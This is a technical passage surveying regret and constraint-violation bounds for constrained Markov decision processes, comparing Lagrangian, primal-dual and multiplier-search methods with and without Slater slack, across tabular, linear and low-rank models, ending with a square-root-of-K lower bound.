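
$$\Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\Phi_k+\eta^2D+\eta\,e_k.$$

The first two terms have the same roles as in RPG-PD, with $D$ of order $U^2$. Learning adds $e_k$, the error in the estimated values of $\pi_k$, with cost errors weighted by up to $U$. The learner plays $\pi_k$, so it collects data on the state-action pairs that affect these values. The errors therefore sum to order $U\sqrt K$ over the run, omitting factors that depend on the size of the problem.

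Müller and colleagues unroll this recursion without using the fact that old estimation errors fade:

$$\Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)^k\,\Phi_1+\tilde O\big(\eta U^2/\tau+\eta U\sqrt k\big).$$

They then translate distance into reward and cost. The reward shortfall in episode $k$ is at most $H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\tau H\ln A$, and the violation is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\tau U+\frac1U\Big(\frac{H^2}\zeta+\tau H\ln A\Big).$$

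The last two terms bound the violation at the regularized solution. As the cap $U$ grows, one term increases and the other decreases, and $U$ has to be larger when the target accuracy is stricter. With exact values, this leads to $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$, $U$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^6$. The theorem for that case gives $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ iterations, but its proof loosely bounds an exponentially decaying term by its average over the run. Using the exponential decay directly would give $1/\varepsilon^8$ up to logarithms.

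For learning, the theorem sets

$$\tau=K^{-1/7},\qquad \eta=\frac{\zeta}{H^2m}K^{-5/7},\qquad U=\frac H\zeta K^{1/14}.$$

The following table shows where the final exponent comes from, with only the powers of $K$:

| Source of error | Size per episode | Total over $K$ episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up, lasting about $1/(\eta\tau)=K^{6/7}$ episodes | $U=K^{1/14}$ at first | $K^{13/14}$ |
| Estimation, $\sqrt{\eta U\sqrt K}$ | $K^{-1/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ |
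| Regularization, $\tau U$ | $K^{-1/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ |
| Finite cap, $1/U$ | $K^{-1/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ |
| Finite step size, $\sqrt{\eta U^2/\tau}$ | $K^{-3/14}$ | $K^{11/14}$ |

Strong regret and strong violation are both of order $K^{13/14}$, which Müller and colleagues write as $K^{0.93}$, so they are only barely sublinear. Leaving out constants, the average error per episode is 0.37 after a million episodes and reaches 0.1 after $10^{14}$, compared with 100 episodes under a $\sqrt K$ bound.

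### Where slack enters, and whether it has to

Müller and colleagues assume Slater's condition with slack $\zeta$ and require $U\ge H/\zeta$. The slack also appears in the step size $\eta$, the violation bound and the theorem's constants. They write that the algorithm requires no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but a user needs $\zeta$ to set $\eta$ and $U$ as the theorem prescribes. Small slack makes the guarantee much worse. With $H=5$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the term $\tau U$ equals $50K^{-1/14}$ and falls below 1 only after about $6\times10^{23}$ episodes.

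They call the dependence on $\zeta$ unavoidable. Their own proof suggests otherwise, although the slack-free version below is not a published theorem. Comparing the regularized solution with the multiplier that equals $U$ for constraint $i$ and 0 for the others gives

$$U\,(V_{c_i}^{\pi_\tau}-b_i)\;\le\;V_r^{\pi_\tau}-V_r^*+\frac{\tau U^2}2+\tau H\ln A.$$

The published proof bounds the reward difference on the right by the optimal multiplier times the excess cost, and then by $H^2/\zeta$. But no policy can earn more than $H$ in an episode, so the difference is at most $H$. This is never worse than $H^2/\zeta$, since $\zeta\le H$. The violation at the regularized solution is therefore at most

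$$\frac{H(1+\tau\ln A)}U+\frac{\tau U}2,$$

for any cap $U>0$ and any feasible problem, including one with zero slack.

The rest of the proof does not need slack either. The regularized saddle point exists because the multipliers lie in a bounded box, and the contraction holds for any such box. If we set $U=K^{1/14}$ and remove $\zeta$ from the step size, the exponent stays at $13/14$ and $\zeta$ no longer appears in the assumptions, the inputs or the bound. The benchmark is still the true constrained optimum.

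Summing the recursion over episodes, instead of bounding each $\Phi_k$ separately, would improve the exponent. After the start-up, $\tau\sum_k\Phi_k$ is then of order $\eta U^2K+U\sqrt K$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound on $\sum_k\sqrt{\Phi_k}$. With $U=K^{1/10}$, $\tau=K^{-1/5}$ and $\eta=K^{-3/5}$, both strong sums are of order $K^{9/10}$, still without requiring slack. However, this version no longer bounds the error of the last policy.

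### What slack buys

Tran and colleagues instead use slack to improve the rate. They fix the cap at $2H(1+\ln A)/\zeta$, which the regularized multiplier provably never reaches. By the identity from the previous section, the violation at the regularized solution is then exactly $\tau$ times the multiplier, so $\tau$ can be of order $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. In the tabular setting, their algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ episodes to return a final policy within $\varepsilon$ when it reuses data from earlier policies, and $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ when it collects fresh data for each policy. They compare these rates with the $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ implied by the theorem of Müller and colleagues.

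Part of that improvement comes from requiring a guarantee only for the final policy. Müller and colleagues tune their parameters for the strong sums, which requires a start-up much shorter than the run. If only the final policy matters, the start-up can take up nearly the whole run, and their inequalities already give $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ up to logarithms. The rest of the improvement comes from the fixed cap. The $1/\varepsilon^6$ result also depends on a long start-up, so it does not imply strong regret of order $K^{5/6}$. Summing the recursion with a fixed cap would give that exponent, but with the different parameters $\tau=K^{-1/6}$ and $\eta=K^{-1/2}$.

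The faster rate is also sensitive to small slack. With data reuse, the bound is proportional to $1/(\zeta\varepsilon)^6$, so it is a million times larger at a slack of 0.1 than at a slack of 1. Ignoring other constants, the $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ calculation with a growing cap gives a better guarantee once $\zeta$ is below $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which is about 0.05 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

One extension that Müller and colleagues suggest also requires slack. The learner can make most episodes strictly safe, and not just safe up to $\varepsilon$, by tightening each limit by a margin of order $K^{-1/28}$. The tightened problem must remain feasible, and the margin is still 0.61 after a million episodes, again leaving out constants.

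### Experiments with regularized learning

Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. They made the constrained quantity high where the reward is low, plus some noise, because if the two were independent, a policy could often earn high reward and satisfy the constraint easily, leaving little cause for oscillation. They compared the algorithm with its unregularized counterpart, OptPrimalDual-CMDP. For each algorithm, they tried six parameter settings and reported the best, averaged over five runs.

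The unregularized method kept crossing the limit throughout learning, while the regularized method's oscillations died down. The unregularized method had lower weak regret, but the regularized one had lower strong regret and violation. A larger learning rate made the unregularized method oscillate faster but did not change the size of the swings, which only the regularization weight affected. A regularized version of OptDual-CMDP, which replans in every episode, performed similarly, although the paper proves no regret bound for it.

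These results support the mechanism but do not test the parameters in the theorem. Müller and colleagues report that they would need many episodes to see a benefit with the theoretical settings. Under those settings, the start-up time $1/(\eta\tau)$ for this problem is $25K^{6/7}/\zeta$, which even at a slack of 1 exceeds $K$ until $K$ reaches about 6 billion episodes. None of the experiments varies the slack or includes OptCMDP.

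### A multiplier that switches

Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reach $\sqrt K$ for both strong sums without regularization. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, does not adjust the multiplier gradually. After playing $\pi_k$, it estimates the policy's cost optimistically, using the average transition probabilities and the lower ends of the confidence intervals for the costs. For each constraint separately it then sets

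$$\lambda_{k,i}=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the estimated cost is within the limit,}\\ W=(H+1)/\zeta&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learner subtracts the cost terms, weighted by these multipliers, from the reward at every pair it visited. It passes the result as a loss to PO-DB, a policy optimization algorithm for unconstrained MDPs by Luo and colleagues (2021). PO-DB has regret of order $\sqrt K$ even if an adversary chooses the losses. CPD-PO needs this property because the loss changes whenever a multiplier switches, and the switches depend on the learner's policies. PO-DB updates the action probabilities state by state, so the learner never solves a linear program.

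A multiplier that jumps between two extremes might seem likely to make oscillation worse. But it jumps in response to the current policy, which turns the linear price into a one-sided penalty. Leaving out estimation errors, the value of $\pi_k$ in the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)=V_r^{\pi_k}-W\sum_i[V_{c_i}^{\pi_k}-b_i]_+.$$

By duality, violating the constraints can raise the reward above $V_r^*$ by at most $H/\zeta$ per unit of violation. The penalty $W$ is larger, so $L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)$ never exceeds $V_r^*$. The optimal policy satisfies the constraints, so its Lagrangian value is at least $V_r^*$ for any multipliers. The gap $L(\pi^*,\lambda_k)-L(\pi_k,\lambda_k)$ is therefore nonnegative in every episode, and gaps from different episodes cannot cancel each other. PO-DB bounds the sum of these gaps by order $W\sqrt K$.

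In the two-action example, every probability of playing fast has the same Lagrangian value at the optimal multiplier of 1, so maximizing the Lagrangian does not single out the optimal policy. With $\zeta=0.25$ and $H=1$, CPD-PO instead uses $W=8$. The penalized reward then rises with slope 1 up to a probability of 0.25 and falls with slope 7 beyond it, so its maximum is at the optimal policy. PO-DB changes the policy in small steps, whereas the dual method of the first section jumped from one pure action to the other.

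### How slack cancels from the violation bound

Each gap is at least as large as the reward shortfall, which gives the bound on strong regret. For the violation, the excess penalty matters. Since breaking the limits gains at most $H/\zeta$ per unit and costs $(H+1)/\zeta$, each gap is at least $1/\zeta$ times the total excess. The sum of the gaps is itself proportional to $1/\zeta$, so multiplying by $\zeta$ removes it from the violation bound. With high probability the theorems give

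$$\text{strong regret}\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{mH^3X\sqrt{AK}+mH^5}\zeta\Big),\qquad \text{strong violation}\le\tilde O\big(mH^3X\sqrt{AK}+mH^5\big),$$

where $X$ is about $SH$, as in the bounds for WC-OPS.

Stradi and colleagues point out that their violation bound does not depend on the slack. But they still assume Slater's condition, their algorithm takes $\zeta$ as an input to set $W$, and their regret bound contains $1/\zeta$. At zero slack the penalty would be infinite. Their bounds are larger than those of OptCMDP by a factor of about $mH^2$ for violation and $mH^2/\zeta$ for regret. With one constraint and 10 steps, these factors are 100 and $100/\zeta$. The paper contains no experiments.

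Some of this could be improved easily by increasing the penalty. The current penalty $W$ is only $1+1/H$ times the multiplier bound $H/\zeta$, and the violation bound is proportional to $W/(W-H/\zeta)=H+1$. A penalty of $2H/\zeta$ would reduce that factor to 2 and at most double the regret bound.

More importantly, the argument only needs a penalty above every entry of some optimal multiplier, and it uses $1/\zeta$ only to bound those entries. In the two-action example, $W=2$ is always enough, like the cap of 2 in the first section. The formula of Stradi and colleagues gives $W=200$ at $\zeta=0.01$, which makes the regret bound a hundred times larger than necessary.

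A user who has no bound on the multiplier can let the penalty grow with the length of the run, as PDGD-OPS and PDB-PS do with their caps. With $W=K^{1/4}$, the same proof gives strong regret of order $K^{3/4}$ and strong violation of order $\sqrt K$ once $K^{1/4}$ is at least twice the largest entry of some optimal multiplier. Every feasible finite CMDP has an optimal multiplier. This result is also derived from the published argument and is not a theorem in the paper. The run must last at least 16 episodes if the largest entry is 1, and $1.6\times10^{13}$ if it is 1,000. In shorter runs the violation is still at most of order $K^{3/4}$, because no episode can gain more than $H$ in reward by breaking the limits, but regret has only a weak bound.

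### The 2020 question and the remaining gap

Together, the two papers show that efficient Lagrangian methods can have strong bounds, even of order $\sqrt K$, which Efroni and colleagues had left as an open question in 2020. But both papers changed the method to get these bounds. Neither shows that the original OptDual-CMDP or OptPrimalDual-CMDP has sublinear strong regret, and the experiments of Müller and colleagues suggest that these methods do not.

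Slack is a separate matter, and on that point the published Lagrangian results are still behind OptCMDP:

| Result | Strong regret | Strong violation | Assumes $\zeta>0$ | Takes $\zeta$ as input | $\zeta$ in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, OptCMDP | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | no | no | none |
| Müller and colleagues | $K^{13/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ | yes | yes | both |
| The same algorithm, $U=K^{1/14}$ (derived) | $K^{13/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ | no | no | none |
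| Stradi and colleagues, CPD-PO | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | yes | yes | regret only |
| The same algorithm, $W=K^{1/4}$, long runs (derived) | $K^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt K$ | no | no | none |

Later work has mostly improved the rates and kept the assumption of strict feasibility. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) shows that the last policy converges and that strong violation barely grows, but the constants in its convergence lemma still contain $H/\zeta$. The derived rows show that the assumption can be dropped, but the regret rate is then slower. No Lagrangian method discussed here matches OptCMDP's $\sqrt K$ for both strong sums without some prior bound on the multiplier.

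## Large state spaces: strong violation bounds with linear and low-rank models

Function approximation replaces the table of states and actions with a model that has far fewer unknowns, so its guarantees need not grow with the number of states. The occupancy-measure LP does not carry over directly to such models, and most work on them returns to multipliers. Some of it still achieves strong bounds without slack, but the strongest versions require either heavy computation or more feedback.

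### Linear models and the trouble with the LP

A linear CMDP comes with a known feature map $\phi$, which describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers. Transitions, rewards and costs are all linear in these features:

$$p_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_{r,h}\rangle,\qquad c_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_{c,h}\rangle.$$

The learner does not know $\mu_h$, which can take a different value at every state. But for any value function $V$, the expected value of the next state is $\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle$ with $w=\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')$, so the learner only has to estimate the $d$ entries of $w$. It does this by least-squares regression, working backward from the last step, and adds a bonus of $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over earlier visits. A table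 is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own coordinate, so $d=SA$ and the bonus after $n$ visits to a pair is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$.

The LP has a variable for every state-action pair and a flow condition for every state, and linear transitions reduce neither number. *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) reviews attempts to adapt the LP to unconstrained linear MDPs. Most still need a finite state space. One reduces the number of variables with a small "core set" of pairs, but the user must know this set, which is generally difficult to find. Backward regression avoids this difficulty, but it cannot enforce a limit on total cost. It can handle a fixed multiplier, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP.

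The learner computes the next step's value function from the same data that it uses for the regression, so the error bound must hold for every value function that the algorithm could produce. The bonus therefore grows with the logarithm of the covering number, which is the number of meaningfully different value functions. Complicated policies produce more of these functions and so require larger bonuses.

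### A new multiplier search in every episode

Ghosh and colleagues choose the multiplier from scratch before each episode. In terms of costs, the search starts at $\lambda=0$ and computes optimistic values $\hat Q_r$ and $\hat Q_c$ for the softmax policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,[\hat Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\hat Q_c(s,a)]\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sqrt K\ln A}{4H}.$$

If the policy's estimated cost $\hat V_c$ is within the limit, the learner plays the policy. Otherwise it raises $\lambda$ by a small step $\eta$ and tries again. Once $\lambda$ reaches its cap of $\sqrt K$, the learner plays the policy whatever its estimated cost.

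The softmax makes the policy change smoothly with the estimates, which allows control of the covering number. A greedy policy can switch actions after a tiny change in the estimates, making its reward and cost jump. The softmax also makes the estimated cost a continuous function of $\lambda$, so with a small enough $\eta$ the search stops within order $1/K$ of the limit. In the two-action example with known costs, $\zeta=0.25$ and $K=10{,}000$, the search stops at about $\lambda=1.063$. The resulting policy plays fast a quarter of the time, and the dual method of the first section could never play it.

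The proof needs no bound on the optimal multiplier. Let $\lambda_k$ be the multiplier in episode $k$ and $V_c^*\le b$ the cost of the optimal policy. Optimism and the softmax give

$$(V_r^*-\hat V_r^k)+\lambda_k(\hat V_c^k-V_c^*)\;\le\;\frac{H\ln A}\alpha=\frac{4H^2}{\sqrt K}.$$

If the search stops at a positive multiplier, $\hat V_c^k$ is at most order $1/K$ below the limit. The penalty term can then add at most order $\lambda_k/K\le1/\sqrt K$ to the reward shortfall. If the search reaches the cap with $\hat V_c^k>b$, the penalty term only helps the regret bound. No policy can gain more than $H$ in reward, so the inequality also gives

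$$\hat V_c^k-b\;\le\;\frac H{\sqrt K}+\frac{4H^2}K.$$

Over $K$ episodes, this excess adds up to at most $H\sqrt K+4H^2$, even if the cap is far below the optimal multiplier. For example, suppose the limit is 0 and an action has reward 1 and cost 0.001. The optimal multiplier is at least 1,000, but the cap for 10,000 episodes is 100, so the learner takes this action nearly every time, and the total violation is only about 10.

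The remaining error comes from estimation. With high probability, regret and strong violation are both at most

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}\big).$$

Ghosh and colleagues do not assume slack, and $\zeta$ appears in neither their algorithm's inputs nor the bound. They state the regret bound for the weak sum, but the argument limits the reward shortfall in each episode separately, so it also covers strong regret. A tabular version of the algorithm matches OptCMDP's bound of order $S\sqrt{AH^4K}$. The Lagrangian methods from the earlier section on stabilized multipliers did not achieve this without a prior bound on the multiplier.

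The drawback is the small step size, $\eta=1/(d^{H-1}K^{1.5H}(\ln A)^H)$. A change in the multiplier affects the estimates at the last step, which affect the regression at the step before, and the possible effect grows with each step back. With $d=10$, $H=5$ and $K=10{,}000$, ignoring the factor of $\ln A$, the search may try $10^{36}$ multipliers in a single episode.

Bisection seems to reduce the $10^{36}$ evaluations to about 120, in high-precision arithmetic, although the paper does not use it. If the estimated cost is above the limit at $\lambda=0$ and within it at the cap, the learner can repeatedly halve the interval, keeping the estimated cost above the limit at one endpoint and within it at the other. Because the estimated cost is continuous in $\lambda$, its value at the second endpoint ends up close to the limit as well as within it, which is all the proof requires.

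In their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues use a much larger step, of order $1/(H\sqrt K)$. They run 300,000 episodes with $H=10$ and average over 10 trials. Their method's policies are feasible after about 150,000 episodes, while strong violation keeps growing for two primal-dual methods designed for weak violation. Those methods get slightly more reward because their policies are infeasible. The main experiment uses tabular features, so it does not test the method on a large state space.

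*Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (Peng, Zu and colleagues, 2026) gives a computationally efficient method for linear CMDPs. The method's strong regret and strong violation are of order $\sqrt K$ when the constraints have slack and $K^{3/4}$ when they do not. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) achieves regret of order $\sqrt K$ with no violation in any episode but, like DOPE, requires a known strictly feasible policy.

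### Adversarial losses and the cost of mixing policies

When losses change arbitrarily, the learner cannot replan from past averages and has to update its policy gradually. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gave the first sublinear bounds for this setting. The learner sees the whole loss function after each episode, but it sees costs, which come from a fixed distribution, only along the path it takes.

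Their proof uses slack to keep the multiplier from growing. In simplified form, for a strictly feasible policy $\bar\pi$,

$$\lambda_{k+1}^2-\lambda_k^2\;\lesssim\;-\zeta\lambda_k+D_{\rm KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

The first term reduces a large multiplier, but the divergence can be infinite if $\pi_k$ almost never takes an action that $\bar\pi$ takes. The usual remedy is to mix a little of the uniform policy into $\pi_k$ before each update. In a linear CMDP, this mixing makes the policies more complicated, and after $n$ mixing steps the logarithm of the covering number is of order $n^2d^2$. Mixing in every episode would therefore make the bonuses far too large.

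Yu, Bae and Lee mix only once every $K^{3/4}$ episodes. The $K^{1/4}$ mixing steps enlarge the bonuses by a factor of $K^{1/4}$, which raises the estimation error from order $\sqrt K$ to $K^{3/4}$. Infrequent mixing also requires a small multiplier step, of order $K^{-3/4}$. They obtain

$$R\le\tilde O\Big(\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4}+dH^3\big)K^{3/4}+d^3H^4\sqrt K+\frac{H^6}{\zeta^2}K^{1/4}+\frac{dH^6}{\zeta^2}\Big),$$

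$$C\le\tilde O\Big(\Big(\frac{dH^5}\zeta+\sqrt{d^3H^4}\Big)K^{3/4}+d^3H^4\sqrt K\Big),$$

where $C$ is weak violation. The algorithm does not take $\zeta$ as an input, but the theorem assumes Slater's condition. Slack affects the leading term of the violation bound and only lower-order terms of the regret bound.

The experiment shows why the type of violation matters. Over 100,000 episodes of a job-scheduling problem, cumulative violation rises quickly at first and later returns to zero, which is possible only if the sum is weak.

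### A multiplier that counts only positive violations

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* removes both the mixing and the slack. It combines the exponential weight of Sinha and Vaze with the adaptive regularizer that Yu and colleagues developed for online convex optimization. The loss and cost functions may both be adversarial, and the learner sees them in full after each episode.

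The version for strong violation keeps a running total $Z_k$, called the proxy, and computes the multiplier from it:

$$Z_{k+1}=Z_k+[\hat V_c^k-b]_+-R_k,\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\min\{\nu e^{\nu Z_{k+1}},\,K^8\}.$$

$\hat V_c^k$ is an optimistic estimate of the cost of $\pi_k$. The rate $\nu$ is at most $1/(36H\sqrt K)$, and the regularizer is

$$R_k=108\,\nu H^2+\beta_R\frac{\lambda_k}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_k^2}},$$

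where $\beta_R$ is of order $\sqrt{dH^5}$ up to logarithms. An episode below the limit adds nothing to the proxy, so it cannot offset an earlier violation. Only the regularizer lowers $Z_k$.

The policy update needs a further change. Its analysis compares expected total costs, and the clipped excess $[\hat V_c^k-b]_+$ is not an expected total cost. The algorithm therefore uses a masked multiplier $\bar\lambda_k$, which equals $\lambda_k$ if the estimated cost is at or above the limit and 0 otherwise. Then

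$$\lambda_k[\hat V_c^k-b]_+=\bar\lambda_k(\hat V_c^k-b),$$

and the right-hand side is linear in the cost again. CPD-PO switches its multiplier on and off in the same way, but its penalty has a fixed size that depends on $1/\zeta$. Here the penalty grows until it is large enough.

With $\hat Q_\ell^\tau$ and $\hat Q_c^\tau$ for the estimated loss and cost values in episode $\tau$, the new policy is

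$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac1{\alpha_k}\sum_\tau\big[\hat Q_\ell^\tau(s,a)+\bar\lambda_\tau\hat Q_c^\tau(s,a)\big]\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac H2\sqrt{\sum_\tau(1+\bar\lambda_\tau)^2}.$$

The sums cover the current epoch. A new epoch begins, with a uniform policy, when the data have become much more informative. This update, called follow the regularized leader, uses a policy's distance from the uniform policy. That distance is at most $\ln A$ for any policy, so the update needs no mixing to keep a divergence finite.

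The cap of $K^8$ on the multiplier has a purely statistical purpose. Without it, the only bound on the multiplier available in advance would be exponential in $K$, and the logarithm of the covering number could be of order $d^2K$ instead of $d^2\log K$. The proof shows that, with high probability, the multiplier stays at order $K^{3.5}$ up to logarithms, so it never reaches the cap in sufficiently long runs. Like the cap of $\sqrt K$ in the method of Ghosh and colleagues, this cap does not have to exceed $1/\zeta$.

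From there, the argument for online convex optimization carries over and shows that regret plus $e^{\nu Z_{K+1}}-1$ is at most of order $\sqrt K$.

Theorem 9 states that, for $H\ge2$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm's regret and strong violation are both

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\sqrt{dH^5K}+d^3H^4\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The notation hides powers of logarithms in $d$, $H$, $A$, $K$ and $1/\delta$. The theorem assumes a policy that is feasible in every episode but no slack, and $\zeta$ is neither an input nor part of the bound. Regret is the weak sum.

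For $d=10$ and $H=5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls below the trivial bound $HK$ after about 215,000 episodes. The weak-violation bound of Yu, Bae and Lee takes $1.5\times10^{19}$ episodes at a slack of 0.1, and about 5 trillion even at the largest possible slack, 5. But the newer algorithm also has large constants. With two actions, its multiplier cannot reach 1 in a run of fewer than about 390,000 episodes, even if every policy exceeds the limit by the maximum amount.

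The computation is manageable compared with the original search of Ghosh and colleagues. The stated operation count for the weak-violation version is of order $d^3HK+d^2AHK^2$, regardless of the number of states, and the changes for strong violation add little. For a million episodes of the same problem, that is about $10^{15}$ operations.

### Low-rank models: when the features are unknown

In a low-rank CMDP, the transition probabilities factor in the same way, but the learner does not know $\phi$ and has to find it in a given class of candidates. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, study this problem with discounted rewards and costs, scaled so that totals lie between 0 and 1. They assume the class is finite and contains the true model.

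In each round, their algorithm samples a state that the previous policy visits and observes three transitions from there. It chooses each action uniformly at random with probability $k^{-p}$ and otherwise follows the previous policy. It then fits the features by maximum likelihood and searches for a new policy. As in the method of Ghosh and colleagues, the search raises the multiplier from 0 and builds a softmax policy from optimistic values. The cap on the multiplier is lower, $K^{1/4}$, and the stopping test is stricter.

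Ghosh and colleagues stop when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, which allows a violation as large as the estimation error. Zhou and colleagues instead require a pessimistic estimate to be within the limit. A policy that passes this test is feasible with high probability, so violations occur only in rounds where no policy passes before the cap. With zero slack this may be every round, because the pessimistic estimate adds a margin for uncertainty and no policy's true cost is below the limit by that much.

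For $p=0$, and omitting factors other than $K$ and $\zeta$, the theorem gives

$$\text{regret}\le\tilde O(K^{3/4}),\qquad \text{strong violation}\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{\sqrt K}\zeta\Big)+O(\zeta^{-4}).$$

The second violation term comes from the cap. In these units, Slater's condition bounds the optimal multiplier by $1/\zeta$, so the proof can use the cap only once $K^{1/4}\ge1/\zeta$, or $K\ge\zeta^{-4}$. In shorter runs, it falls back on the trivial bound of 1 per episode. Leaving out constants, that allows violation in all of the first

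- $0.1^{-4}=10{,}000$ episodes when $\zeta=0.1$;
- $0.01^{-4}=100$ million episodes when $\zeta=0.01$.

The algorithm does not take the slack $\zeta$ as an input, but as with Triple-Q, a user who doesn't know $\zeta$ cannot tell whether the run is long enough.

The trivial bound seems unnecessary. In a round that ends at the cap $U=K^{1/4}$, the argument for Ghosh and colleagues' method limits the excess to about $1/U$ plus estimation error, even without slack. Summing over the episodes gives strong violation of order $K^{3/4}+\sqrt K$, omitting the same factors. In the short runs where the published proof uses the trivial bound, $K^{3/4}$ is no larger than $\sqrt K/\zeta$, so the $\zeta^{-4}$ term would disappear. At 10,000 episodes and $\zeta=0.1$, the bound would be about 1,000 instead of 10,000. The paper does not state this bound as a theorem.

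The published bounds also cover only violations by the policies that the search returns, not by the other actions the learner takes to collect data. For $p=0$, those actions are uniformly random. If the learner instead deploys the mixture of its policy and random actions, the best balance is $p=1/8$, and regret and strong violation both rise to order $K^{7/8}$. These rates still leave out some of the steps taken to collect data. The theorem also assumes exact planning and a positive gap in the optimistic action scores. The gap assumption is delicate because a softmax policy randomizes substantially only between actions with nearly equal scores.

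Zhou and colleagues also analyze a simpler algorithm that caps the multiplier at $2/\zeta$ and bounds weak violation. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses a similar cap, $2H/\zeta$, and bounds regret and violation by order $K^{3/4}/\zeta$. Both results assume slack and require its value to be known.

### Slack in the results, and the missing counterparts

The table gives only the powers of $K$. The low-rank rates are for returned policies with $p=0$.

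| Result | Regret | Violation | Assumes $\zeta>0$ | Takes $\zeta$ as input | $\zeta$ in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, linear | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, strong | no | no | none |
| Yu, Bae and Lee, linear | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{3/4}$, weak | yes | no | both |
| *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, strong | no | no | none |
| Zhou and colleagues, low-rank, multiplier search | $K^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt K$, strong | yes | no, but $K$ must exceed $\zeta^{-4}$ | violation |
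| Zhou and colleagues, low-rank, simpler algorithm | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, weak | yes | yes | regret |

Several tabular guarantees that need no slack have no published counterpart among these results. For example, OptCMDP, from Efroni and colleagues, achieves $\sqrt K$ for both strong sums in polynomial time. For linear models, the published search of Ghosh and colleagues takes time exponential in $H$, the bound for the efficient method of Peng and colleagues worsens to $K^{3/4}$ without slack, and Theorem 9 covers only weak regret. Bisection would close this gap if the argument above is correct.

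Limited feedback is a larger obstacle. Roy and Das handle adversarial losses and costs in the tabular setting when the learner sees only the values along its path, and their bound on strong violation requires no slack. The linear algorithm behind Theorem 9 needs the full loss and cost functions, and its paper leaves efficient learning from less feedback as an open problem. WC-OPS, from *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, also works with partial feedback and adapts to stochastic or adversarial costs without being told which it has. None of the linear methods does both, and none bounds the number of bad episodes independently of the length of the run, as Kalagarla and colleagues do in the tabular setting. For low-rank models, every published bound discussed here assumes slack.

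## What cannot be guaranteed without slack

OptCMDP and several later methods keep strong violation to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes without needing slack. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate for all feasible problems. With slack $\zeta$, a learner's total violation can stop growing, or the learner can satisfy the constraints in every episode, but its regret bound then has to contain $1/\zeta$.

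### The $\sqrt K$ barrier

Suppose a problem has one state, one step, two actions and a limit of 1/2 on expected cost. The cost is 1 with probability 1/2 for one action and $1/2+\epsilon$ for the other, where $\epsilon=1/(2\sqrt K)$, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows all of this except which action is which. The slack is zero, and a policy that plays the higher-cost action with probability $x$ exceeds the limit by $\epsilon x$.

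Detecting a bias of $\epsilon$ in a coin takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2=4K$ tosses, and the learner has only $K$. More precisely, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's observations under the two labellings grows by about $2\epsilon^2$ per episode, to about 1/2 after $K$ episodes. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most about 1/2 between the labellings. The expected number of times the learner plays the first action therefore differs by at most $K/2$. Adding the expected violations under the two labellings gives at least

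$$\epsilon\Big(K-\frac K2\Big)=\frac{\sqrt K}4,$$

so under one of them the expected violation is at least $\sqrt K/8$. That is 12.5 for 10,000 episodes and 125 for a million. Rewards play no part in this argument, so a learner that ignores reward and only tries to be safe faces the same bound.

With one constraint and zero slack, the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, so violation is regret in the unconstrained problem of minimizing cost. Lower bounds on regret for ordinary MDPs therefore also apply to violation. The usual hard examples all have the same optimal value, so knowing the limit doesn't help the learner. This gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ on violation. The gap between this bound and OptCMDP's upper bound is the same as for regret.

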